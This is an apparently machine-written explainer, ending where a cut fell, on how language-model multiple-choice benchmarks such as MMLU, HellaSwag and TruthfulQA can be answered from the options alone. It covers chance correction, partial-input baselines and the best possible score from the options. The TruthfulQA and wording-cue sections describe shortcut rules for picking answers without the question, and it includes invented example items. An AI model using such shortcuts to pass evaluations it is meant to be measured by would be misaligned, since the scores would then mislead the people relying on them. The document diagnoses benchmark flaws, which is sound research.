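# How models answer multiple-choice tests from the options alone

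## What does it mean to answer a test without its question?

A multiple-choice test gives a question and a few possible answers, one of which is right. Schools use these tests because they are quick to mark. AI researchers use them for much the same reason when comparing language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue it or answer questions about it. People treat the score as a measure of knowledge or reasoning because they assume that the test-taker needs the question to find the answer. For many published tests, that assumption is false.

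Here is an invented item with its question removed:

A) It never needs water.
B) It always grows beside rivers.
C) Its small, waxy leaves lose less water than broad ones would, which usually lets it survive a dry season.
D) It makes all of its own rain.

Most readers will pick C, which is right. The missing question was "How does the creosote bush survive long dry spells?" Option C is the longest and the only cautious one, while the others contain "never", "always" and "all". According to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, writers of real exams, both novice and experienced, also tend to make the correct option the longest because they want to put it beyond dispute.

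Test designers call the question part of an item the "stem" and the incorrect options "distractors". An answer-option artefact is a pattern in the options that helps identify the correct one but is unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure. The length of option C is an artefact because it has nothing to do with botany.

### The logic of withholding the stem

If the stem is necessary to answer an item, the options alone hold no information about which of them is correct. A system that never sees the stem should then score at chance in the long run, whatever rule it uses to choose. If it scores clearly higher, the stem was not necessary for at least some of the items. Researchers call the score of a system that receives only part of each item a partial-input baseline. When that part is the options, the score is called choices-only accuracy.

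A score at chance proves much less. It shows that one system found nothing in the options, and a better one might.

A high score also leaves open what kind of information the options held. *Multiple-Choice Answers*, a short note on a high-school graduation test in Ohio, prints real options without their stems. One set reads 7000 kg, 0.0007 kg, 0.007 kg and 2 kg. A reader may notice that three of the four are a 7 with the decimal point in different places, guess that the task was to convert 7 grams into kilograms, and choose 0.007 kg, which is correct. That reader has reconstructed the question and done the arithmetic the examiner wanted. In *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in tests, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) regard this sort of reconstruction as much less of a problem than relying on a shallow cue, such as which option is the odd one out, but choices-only accuracy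 does not distinguish between the two.

### Chance, and how to correct for it

Random guessing on an item with k options is correct with probability 1/k, which is 25% for four options and 50% for two. A system can beat chance without reading anything if the answer key is uneven. If B is the most frequent answer, correct on 30 of 100 four-option items, a system that always answers B scores 30%. This is the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the position that is most often correct or, where every item has the same set of labels, the most frequent label.

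The majority baseline can be much higher than chance. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a program on only one sentence from each pair in Add-one RTE, a dataset with two possible labels. The program scored 85.27%, the same as the majority baseline, because it had learned to give the more common label every time. Comparing that score only with the 50% chance level would wrongly suggest a serious leak.

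Scores from tests with different numbers of options need a common scale before anyone can compare them. The chance-corrected score provides one:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score corrected for guessing is 0 for performance at chance and 1 for a perfect paper. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, built a program that judged the options almost entirely by their surface. On the four-option entrance examinations for specialist training in the Spanish health service, it found the correct option 34.4% of the time. Its corrected score is (0.344 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.125, the same as for a candidate who knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest.

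The Spanish examiners already apply this correction to people. They give three points for a right answer and subtract one for a wrong answer, so a candidate who answers every item with accuracy *a* averages 3*a* − (1 − *a*) = 4*a* − 1 points per item. This is three times the chance-corrected score, and random guessing has an expected score of zero.

The size of the test also affects whether a score could be luck. The four examinations had 839 valid items. A guesser would get about 210 right, with a standard deviation of roughly 12.5. The program got 289, more than six standard deviations above guessing. On a quiz of 40 such items, 14 right answers would be a slightly higher percentage but could easily be luck.

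### Two ways to run the test

The simpler method is to give a general language model the lettered options without the stem and ask for a letter. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four models on three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). Before each item they put between 5 and 25 solved examples, also without stems, to show the model what kind of reply they wanted. When a model gave an unusable answer, such as "(E)" on a four-option item, they gave it 0.25 of a mark, the expected score of a random guess. Choices-only accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark.

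The other method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories, on the options of other items. The Spanish study used a classifier that weighed 11 features of each option, including length, position, numerals, negation and absolute terms. It learned the weights from three of the examinations and then answered the fourth, and the researchers repeated this until it had been tested on each examination. They kept all the options of an item together, so the classifier never learned from part of an item that it would later have to answer. One feature counted the words an option shared with the stem, which gave the classifier some information about the question. That feature cannot have helped much, because choosing the longest option alone scored 34.6%.

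The two methods measure somewhat different things. A language model can use anything it learned in training, including facts, habits of phrasing and conceivably the test itself, so a high score shows that the items can be answered without their stems but not why. A classifier with 11 crude features has no medical knowledge built in, so any pattern it finds is a surface regularity that carries over from one test paper to the next. But it can find only patterns that its features can express, and it needs similar items to learn from. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a test is sound.

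### Where the idea came from

Examiners knew about this problem in people before it was seen in models. According to *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*, Thorndike introduced the concept of test-wiseness in 1951. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as the capacity to use a test's characteristics and format, or the test-taking situation, to get a high score. A test-wise candidate scores higher than an equally able candidate who is not test-wise.

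*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* gives a medical example. The question is what a blood test will show in a drowsy 20-year-old, and the options are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, normal blood sugar, low calcium and metabolic alkalosis (blood that is too alkaline). Blood sugar has to be low, high or normal, so one of those three options must be true of any patient. A candidate who sees this can drop the other two and improve the odds of guessing correctly from one in five to one in three without reading about the patient.

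Test-wiseness covers more than answering from the options. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) presented a test with six groups of items, each built around one principle. One principle was the length of the correct option. Another was a cue linking the stem to an option, which only helps someone who can see the stem. The 39 entering medical students who took the test averaged 64.1% and 65.7% on its two forms.

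In *Convergence principles*, White and Zammarelli (1981) proposed that the options alone in some common intelligence tests contain information about which one is correct. They used set theory to state three principles for deducing the answer from the options, applied them to two tests, and reported an experiment that supported them. Decades later, researchers found the same weakness in RAVEN, a collection of computer-generated visual puzzles for testing machines.

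An early and instructive case in language research was the Story Cloze Test, a test of common sense from *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016). Each item consists of four sentences of a story and two possible endings. The designers wanted items that nobody could answer without the story, so they had the same paid online worker write both endings to a story and required each ending to be sensible when read alone. They also ran a kind of partial-input check, using a program that ignored the story and chose the ending whose main event got more hits in a search engine. The program scored 52.0%, against 51.3% for always choosing the first ending, which suggested that the endings alone did not reveal the answer.

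The endings alone were often enough to identify the right answer. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on 3,366 endings from the development set, each labeled right or wrong. The classifier used the length of an ending, strings of four characters, and short runs of words in which parts of speech replaced most of the content words. Judging endings one at a time, it was correct 64.5% of the time. For the actual test, because exactly one ending in each pair is right, the researchers reversed the less certain label whenever the classifier gave both endings the same one. Accuracy rose to 72.4%, 2.3 points short of the best published result.

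Schwartz and colleagues traced the leak to the writing assignment. People write differently when they finish a story sensibly than when they spoil it on purpose. The wrong endings had fewer pronouns, for instance, and more negative words such as "hates". Having the same author write both endings removed differences between authors but not between tasks. The search-engine check didn't detect this difference in style because it measured how common the events were.

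A year later two groups found the same thing in natural language inference. In this task a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Every item has the same three labels, so this is not an ordinary multiple-choice test, but the premise corresponds to the stem and the hypothesis to an option. For a large collection called SNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave only the hypotheses to an off-the-shelf classifier that looks at words and pairs of adjacent words. It chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 34.3% of the time. Workers who needed a contradiction had often just added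 a word like "not" or "nobody". On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, the same method scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

Poliak and colleagues used a neural network that reads the hypothesis as a sequence, and it scored 69.00% on SNLI. A program that ignores nearly all word order scored 67.0%, so most of the signal probably comes from single words and short phrases. Correcting for chance turns that 67.0% into 0.505, because SNLI has three labels, and turns the Story Cloze result of 72.4%, on two endings, into 0.448, so SNLI leaked more even though its raw score is lower.

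Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only program on ten collections, and it beat the majority baseline significantly on six. The largest relative gains came where people had written the hypotheses to order, but collections made in other ways could leak too. On one that researchers had assembled automatically from older data, the program scored 86.57%, above the best published result for systems that could read both sentences. The group recommended that future reports on such data include a hypothesis-only score, and researchers still train models of this kind. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one on a pre-trained language model, which already has general knowledge of language, so the distinction between the trained classifier and the prompted model is less clear.

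Gururangan and colleagues also examined how the leak affected the scores of ordinary systems, which see both sentences. They called an SNLI item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it did not. The best of the three systems they tested scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the artefacts. The gap suggests this but does not establish it on its own, because a hypothesis containing "not" may also be easier for a system that does compare the two sentences.

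## How much of a language benchmark can be answered from the options alone?

How much of a benchmark can be answered from the options alone varies widely. Two strong models did no better than guessing on a set of Swiss law exams without seeing the questions. A small model trained on the options of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, picked the right one 87% of the time. The result also depends on the model, because more capable models tend to answer more questions correctly from the same options. Most published figures come from older models, so they probably understate what a current model could do.

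### Asking a model for a letter

The 2024 experiment by Balepur and colleagues, in which choices-only scores nearly always beat the majority baseline, used the tests ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. ARC consists of grade-school science questions. MMLU takes its questions from student exams in 57 subjects, many at college level. Each HellaSwag item describes a situation and offers four possible continuations, a correct one written by a person and three incorrect ones written by a language model.

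LLaMA-2 70B got the highest choices-only score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, which was 33 points above the majority baseline. This Meta model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored lower.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models from six families. They drew 1,000 random items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions in 285 fields. This time they gave the models no solved examples and told them that the question was missing and that they could use "any strategy necessary" to find the answer.

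All 12 models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing would get 25%, so its chance-corrected score was 0.41. On MMLU, the six models with exact published scores scored between 38.8% and 46.5% when they answered immediately.

The most worrying comparison was on SuperGPQA, where some models that answered immediately, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did only slightly better with the question than without it. Their ordinary scores on that benchmark may therefore depend heavily on the options. The gap widened when the models could reason before answering, which suggests that they then made more use of the question.

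The wording of the prompt also affects the score. When the researchers swapped their prompt for a standard one from an evaluation library, GPT-5 Mini's score on ARC with reasoning fell from 52.9% to 49.4%. The models lost points mainly because they declined to answer. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option similarly lowered the score to 48.5%. Both scores are still far above the 25% expected from random guessing, but they show that a low choices-only score can reflect a model's reluctance to guess.

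Scores on some other benchmarks are higher still. Balepur and colleagues audited 12 benchmarks with BenchMarker, using a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The majority answer was correct on 83% of items from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, though in most of these cases the models had also guessed the missing question.

### Models released in 2026

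The best evidence on newer models comes from a single exam. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-option items that a Ukrainian state commission published to test candidates for appeal-court judgeships. Most of the options are complete statements about the law, which a reader can judge to some extent without the question.

Ovcharov first gave only the options to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, eight times per item in random orders. The model chose correctly 38.3% of the time, but its results varied widely between items. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items (11.8%), when guessing would achieve this on about 0.2 items. It was never right on 29.3% of items, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. So the options led the model towards the right answer on some items and away from it on others.

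Haiku's chance-corrected score is about 0.18, but the share of items with a usable giveaway could be higher than 18%, because the items that misled the model cancel out some of those that helped it.

Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, along with a few that lacked enough usable replies. On the remaining 8,128 items, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, GPT-5.4 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%.

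Some models favour certain letters, which can raise their scores if the answer key favours the same letters. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone and subtracted that from its actual score. The remaining excess was 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.5 for GPT-5.4 and 8.1 for Sonnet 4.6. No other model had more than 3.1. The correction is necessary for models like Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 29.2% but answered A on 92% of items and had an excess of only half a point.

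These figures understate how much of the original exam the models could answer from the options alone, because Ovcharov had removed the items that were easiest to answer without the question. On a sample of 200 removed items, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9%. Weighting its two scores by the number of items in each group gives roughly 60% for the whole exam, or 0.47 after correcting for chance. The filter also makes the weaker models seem less able to answer from the options alone than they are. Eleven of the twelve models that Ovcharov tested on the removed items scored between 51.8% and 78.9%.

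A model might do well because the exam was in its training data. The items and their answers have been online since July 2024, and the strongest models were trained later. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor from an item and asked the model to reproduce it word for word. An examiner made up that wording, so nobody could derive it from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the exam. Yet without the question, they answered those items no better than the others.

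That result makes memory unlikely to explain most of the excess, but memory could still have a smaller effect. For Gemini, the difference between the two groups of items could be anywhere from −20 to +14 points, and the check did not include GPT-5.6. It is also unclear how much models rely on memory in medical tests. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve models could reconstruct about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four options. A model could do that by remembering a public test or by inferring what the options have in common.

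Even capable models can score no better than guessing when they see only the options. Ovcharov gave GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the options of 1,655 items from LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss university law exams. Each model scored 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. With the questions, Sonnet scored 64.2% and GPT-5.6 scored 80.8%. Every option in this part of LEXam is something like "i and iii", which refers to numbered statements in the question, so the options alone give a model almost nothing to judge.

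### How much reasoning adds

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. One might expect this to raise choices-only scores sharply, since the model has time to compare the options and consider what the question could have been. In the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues ran each model with and without reasoning. These are the choices-only scores, in per cent, of the six models with exact published figures:

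| Model | ARC, immediate answer | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, immediate answer | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

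GPT-5 Mini gained more than six points on both tests. No other model in the table gained more than 3.4, and scores fell slightly in three of the twelve comparisons. Across all 36 pairings of model and benchmark, reasoning significantly raised choices-only accuracy in 15. With the question visible, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 or 27 (the researchers give both figures).

GPT-5 Mini wrote much more at its high reasoning setting than at its low one, but its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same pattern. Longer reasoning brought no significant gain when the models could see the question either, so these results don't show that the models had used all the information in the options.

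Ovcharov drew a stronger conclusion, that reasoning does not explain why models can answer from the options alone. On 400 of the filtered Ukrainian items, telling Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step raised its options-only accuracy from 34.3% to 38.8%, a change that could easily be chance. When the model also saw the question, the same instruction raised accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5%, which is unlikely to be chance. But the gains of 4.5 and 6.7 points are similar, and 400 items are too few to establish that reasoning helps less when the question is missing.

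In another of Ovcharov's results, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only the options, scored six points higher at its default reasoning setting than at its low setting (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.4 points). DeepSeek R1 wrote more than 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words) per item on average but stayed at chance. Together, the studies suggest that reasoning adds a few points for some models, but that models get most of their choices-only score without it.

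### Training a model on the options

A prompted model has to guess how a benchmark's right answers differ from its wrong ones, but training can teach it the difference. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, by training it further on examples of picking the correct option without seeing the question.

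Where a benchmark had a separate training set, they trained the model on that. Otherwise they split the test items at random, trained the model on one half and tested it on the other. They scored the model only on items it had not seen in this training, so it could not simply memorise the answers.

| Benchmark | Options-only accuracy after training | Chance | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
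| MMLU | 39% | 25% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 51% | 10% | 0.46 |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% | 0.83 |
| YourBench's version of MMLU | 61% | – | – |

The trained model scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per item, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten. It beat guessing by 14 points on the first and 31 on the second. After correction for chance, the scores are 0.19 and 0.34, so by this measure MMLU-Pro is nearly twice as vulnerable, even though the raw scores are similar.

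A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the additional distractors in MMLU-Pro. The extra options lower the expected score from random guessing to 10%, but a trained model can learn to rule them out if they have a recognisable style. A system that could spot all six additions and knew nothing else would choose among the original four options and score 25%.

Chandak and colleagues suspect that the growing use of machine-written options makes these giveaways worse. The result for YourBench, which uses a language model to write questions and options from a document, fits this suspicion. Options-only accuracy was 61% on its imitation of MMLU, against 39% on the original. If the imitation's items also have four options, the corrected score is 0.48. Accuracy was also well above chance on SuperGPQA, whose makers had help from language models. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the benchmarks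 differ in more than who or what wrote the options.

The problem also affects MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. The trained model answered 51% of its items correctly without the image or the question.

### Why training and prompting give different answers

Chandak and colleagues also prompted Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning. It scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 41% after fine-tuning. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.14 and 0.34. The model and the benchmark are the same, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning.

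A prompted model brings general expectations about what a correct answer looks like. It may rate a moderate claim as more likely to be true than an extreme one. But it has no information about the habits of this particular benchmark's writers. Fine-tuning trains the model on many sets of options with the right one marked and adjusts its parameters whenever it chooses badly. The model can then pick up regularities that nobody would think to describe in a prompt, including some that contradict its earlier expectations.

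A prompted model can match or beat a trained one. Qwen3-4B scored 39% on MMLU after training. Command R scored about the same when Balepur and colleagues simply asked it for an answer, and GPT-5 Mini reached 49.2% with reasoning. The two studies did not test exactly the same items, but a ten-point gap is too large for that to explain. Larger models know more about the subjects of MMLU, and much of that knowledge helps even without the question. For example, an option that states something false about cells is less likely to be the answer to a biology question.

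In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large on the options of ARC and HellaSwag. This small model had learned from much less text than the models they prompted, but it scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, well above LLaMA-2 70B's 58.5%. On ARC, it stayed close to the majority baseline, while the prompted models did better. The researchers concluded that HellaSwag's options contain strong statistical patterns, whereas success on ARC depends more on what a model already knows.

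A large model trained on the options could use both the patterns in them and its own knowledge, so it would probably score higher than a small trained model or a large prompted one.

### The best possible score

An exact formula from statistics gives the highest accuracy any system can reach from the options alone. The formula is simplest for a test with two options per item, in random order.

Consider all the ordered pairs of options that such a test could contain. Let P be the probability of each pair when the first option is correct, and Q its probability when the second is correct. The total variation distance between P and Q, or TV, measures how different they are:

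TV = ½ × the sum, over all pairs, of |P − Q|

TV is 0 if every pair is equally likely in both cases and 1 if no pair can occur in both. The highest accuracy that any system can reach from the options alone is:

(1 + TV) / 2

A system with the exact values of P and Q does best by choosing, for each pair, the position that makes that pair more probable. Each position is correct half the time, so the system's accuracy is half the sum of the larger of P and Q over all pairs. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the difference between them. Over all pairs, the half-sums add up to 1, because P and Q each add up to 1, and the half-differences add up to TV. The accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2.

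For an invented example, suppose that the only thing a system can notice is whether an option is cautiously worded. Correct options are cautious 60% of the time and incorrect ones 20% of the time, independently of each other. There are four possible pairs:

| First option, second option | P (first is correct) | Q (second is correct) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious, cautious | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
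| cautious, not cautious | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| not cautious, cautious | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| not cautious, not cautious | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.80, so TV is 0.40 and the best possible accuracy is 70%. A test-taker can reach this by picking the cautious option when there is exactly one and guessing otherwise. This rule gets 48% of items right from the wording and another 22% by luck, which is half of the 44% on which it guesses.

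No rule can do better with that one feature. A system that also used the length of the options might, because additional information can raise TV but never lower it. With the full text of the options, there are too many possible pairs to calculate TV directly, so researchers can only train or prompt a system and measure its accuracy. If its accuracy on a two-option test is *a*, then TV must be at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error.

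That expression is also the chance-corrected score for two options. The simple classifier scored 72.4% on the Story Cloze Test, so the TV of the test's endings is at least about 0.45. Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, so the TV there is at least 0.66.

The same reasoning works for longer lists of options, though the formula no longer reduces to a single distance. With k options, there is one distribution over lists for each position the correct option could occupy. The best possible accuracy is the sum, over all possible lists, of each list's highest probability under any of these k distributions, divided by k.

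The limit refers to the process that produces the items, not to a fixed list of them. On a fixed list, a system could score 100% by memorising the correct options, even if the options had no pattern, so it matters that Chandak and colleagues tested their model on items outside its training set. A random split still leaves similar items on both sides, perhaps from the same writer or source, so the result applies to new items of the same kind and may not carry over to another benchmark.

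Chandak and colleagues report accuracies that are lower bounds on the best accuracy any system could achieve from the options alone. They describe these accuracies as a lower bound on the share of items that a system can solve without the question, but this overstates what raw accuracy shows, since a system that guesses on a ten-option test gets 10% right without solving anything.

Testing with only one weak model can be misleading. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-4B with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, DeBERTa scored about as well on MMLU and HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, it failed to learn the task and did no better than always choosing the same position. The researchers think it could not handle so many options at once. Qwen3-4B scores four times the chance level on MMLU-Pro, so a test with DeBERTa alone would have missed the leak.

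## What in the wording of the options gives the answer away?

Some cues that give an answer away are inside a single option. "It varies, but usually about a week" looks more like a correct answer than "Always a week", even to a reader who sees nothing else. Other cues appear only when a reader compares the options, for example when three agree and the fourth does not.

### Cues that need a comparison

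Here is an invented item without its question:

A) It turns red.
B) It turns blue.
C) It turns green.
D) It stays the same colour.

For the question "What happens to a pure gold coin in a glass of vinegar?", the correct answer, option D, is the odd one out. An examiner who needs three wrong answers can write them easily by varying one mistake, here the belief that vinegar discolours gold. The wrong answers then resemble one another, which makes the correct one stand out.

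If the variations are too slight, the wrong answers become paraphrases, and a reader can rule them out by logic:

A) They are blind.
B) They have no sight at all.
C) They can see.
D) They can see, but only by moonlight.

The question was "Can bats see?" Options A and B mean the same thing, so if either were correct, the other would be too. The item has only one correct answer, so both must be wrong. If D were correct and bats could see only by moonlight, C would also be correct, because bats could still see. D must therefore be wrong too, which leaves C as the answer.

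Picking the odd one out does not always give the correct answer. In the Ohio item with the options 7000 kg, 0.0007 kg, 0.007 kg and 2 kg, the odd one out is 2 kg, which is wrong. Two of the distractors look like the correct answer with the decimal point moved. The correct answer stands out if the item writer made the distractors by varying a mistake, but it blends in if the writer varied the correct answer. To use this pattern, a test-taker has to know or guess which the writer did.

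### The flaw in the original TruthfulQA

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, had both odd ones out and paraphrases among its options. *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) explains that the designers had planned the test for free-form answers, which people or programs would grade against a list of correct and incorrect reference answers. They included many paraphrases in the list to cover more of the ways a model might phrase a reply. The multiple-choice version then used one correct answer and typically four or five incorrect ones from this list as options, so the paraphrases gave the answer away.

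Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed how much a test-taker could gain from this without seeing the questions. They studied 256 items and combined two rules in a simple decision tree, a procedure that chooses its next step according to the result of the last one. One of their examples asks whether water can be turned into wine. Its four options are a plain "no", a plain "yes", "yes" because miracles allow it, and "yes" because Jesus did it. The tree works like this:

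1. Cross out every option that implies another option. If miracles can turn water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so the miracle option cannot be the only correct one. The option about Jesus goes for the same reason. The plain "yes" and the "no" remain.
2. Go back to the full list and look for the odd one out. Three options begin with "yes", so this rule leaves only the "no".
3. Compare the number of options that each rule leaves, and guess at random within the smaller group. Here the smaller group contains only "no", which is correct.

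Turner and Kurzeja calculated that the tree could reach 79.6%, against 22.4% for random guessing. Corrected for chance, the tree's score is 0.74. Most of the gain comes from the odd-one-out rule, which scores 73% when used alone, compared with 49.2% for crossing out options that imply others. Both rules failed on only 37 of the 256 items.

The 79.6% is a theoretical figure based on Turner's own labels for the options. He later reported a logical error in the labelling, which made the 49.2% slightly too high and possibly the 79.6% as well. Deciding which option is odd also takes judgement, and a person who already knows the answer may favour it. When the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules, still without the questions, the tree scored 66.6%. Gemini also knows many of the facts, so its choices may not depend only on the form of the options either. Still, the score is higher than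 the 60% that GPT-4 got at its release when it could see the questions.

Whether a model can use these rules depends on how the tester presents the options. Lin, Chua and Evans note that the original scoring program measured the model's probability for each answer separately and counted the most probable answer as its choice. The options never appeared together in the model's input, so it could not compare them to detect that two were paraphrases. Later users commonly gave the model the whole list and asked it to pick, which made the comparison possible.

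Lin, Chua and Evans doubt that the extra options in the original test helped models much. They made a new version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and nearly every model scored higher on it than on the original. They argue that capable models should have scored higher on the original if the extra options had been helping them.

This is evidence against heavy use of the trick, but models could still be using it moderately, because guessing alone scores 50% on the new two-option version. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions. If it guesses the rest, it will score 80% on the two-option version. To match that on the original, it would have to get half of the remaining questions right, more than twice the rate of random guessing. A model could therefore gain a lot from the paraphrases and still score lower on the original than on the two-option version.

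### Detailed, cautious and negative answers

With only one wrong answer per item, a test-taker has no group of distractors to compare. Cues inside a single option can survive, and the level of detail is one of them. Here is another invented item:

A) Bad weather.
B) Poor steel.
C) Wind made the deck twist until it tore apart.
D) Too much traffic.

The question was "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse in 1940?" and the answer is C. The examiner can describe how the bridge fell. Poor steel didn't cause the collapse, so the examiner would have to invent an account of how it did, and has little reason to.

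Correct answers can also be worded more cautiously than wrong ones. For a question about the largest animal in Loch Ness, TruthfulQA gives "probably the European eel" as the correct answer and the Loch Ness monster as the incorrect one. A writer who cares about accuracy adds "probably" to a claim that somebody might dispute, but has no reason to hedge a wrong answer.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured cues of this kind in the two-option TruthfulQA, whose designers had tried to match the two answers in format and length. They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negative words it contains, how often it hedges, how many words it has, the average length of those words, and how much it repeats words. They trained a simple classifier on some of the 790 pairs and tested it on the rest, changing which pairs they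 held out until they had tested it on all of them.

The classifier never saw a question and judged each of the 1,580 answers by itself. It correctly labelled 68.9% of them as true or false, where guessing would get 50%. Without the two features for negation, its accuracy fell to 58.2%. These are the counts for some of the negative words:

| Word | Correct answers containing it | Incorrect answers containing it |
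|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 |
| not | 96 | 38 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 |
| cannot | 13 | 10 |
| never | 7 | 6 |

A quarter of the correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the incorrect ones. Someone who noticed only this could pick the answer that opens with a negation whenever exactly one does, and guess otherwise. If the openings of the two answers were independent, this rule would pick the right answer on 23.5% of pairs, pick the wrong one on 4.5%, and require a guess on the other 72%, for an overall accuracy of 59.5%.

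Hedging matters much less. About one word in 200 is a hedge in the correct answers, compared with one in 500 in the incorrect ones. That is a clear difference, but hedges are rare in both, and removing this feature lowered the classifier's score by less than one percentage point.

The negations come largely from what TruthfulQA tests. Many of its questions invite a false belief, such as that some harmless act brings bad luck, and the true answer is that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the natural one. The cue is still a problem for a test of truthfulness, because a system could do well by choosing denials, regardless of what it knew about each belief.

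To test whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn to judge answers by their style, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs with the style reversed. The false answers were longer, hedged and full of negations, while the true ones were short, plain assertions. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had told the language model which features to reverse.

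The researchers also tried nine classifiers that used a language model's numerical representation of the whole answer and so could, in principle, use its meaning. Five of them scored below 50% on the reversed pairs. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% on those pairs but 63.4% on another 131 pairs with natural wording, so it had apparently learned the style among other cues. But some of the reversed sentences are contorted. One of the model statements for the false answers begins "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads", and a classifier might misclassify such a sentence for reasons other than having learned the style.

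A negative word can be a cue to different answers in different tests, depending on what the writers were doing when they used it. In SNLI, where workers had to write contradictions, "nobody" was a sign of a contradiction, while in TruthfulQA "nothing" is a sign of a correct answer. "Never" is almost equally common in TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers, although exam candidates learn to distrust it.

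### When a machine writes the wrong answers

The wording of the Story Cloze Test's options gave away answers because its workers wrote differently when they had to write a wrong ending. The difference can be larger when the correct and incorrect answers have different authors. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct continuations, which come from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow, and GPT, a 2018 OpenAI language model, wrote the incorrect ones. A test-taker can therefore look for the ending a person wrote, which is easier than working out which ending follows from the situation.

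Machine-written endings are sometimes easy to recognise. In one wrong ending from HellaSwag, a car seat's colour will improve "if you use vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

The designers knew about the danger because it had already undone an earlier test of theirs. *SWAG* (2018) introduced a collection of four-option items with human-written correct endings and machine-written wrong ones, along with a filter meant to remove differences in style. A language model first wrote many more wrong endings than the test needed. The designers then split the items at random, trained classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, and replaced the generated endings in the other part that the classifiers spotted easily. They repeated this with new splits until the classifiers stopped getting worse. The classifiers used features such as length, word choice, short word sequences, and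 how predictable the text was to a language model.
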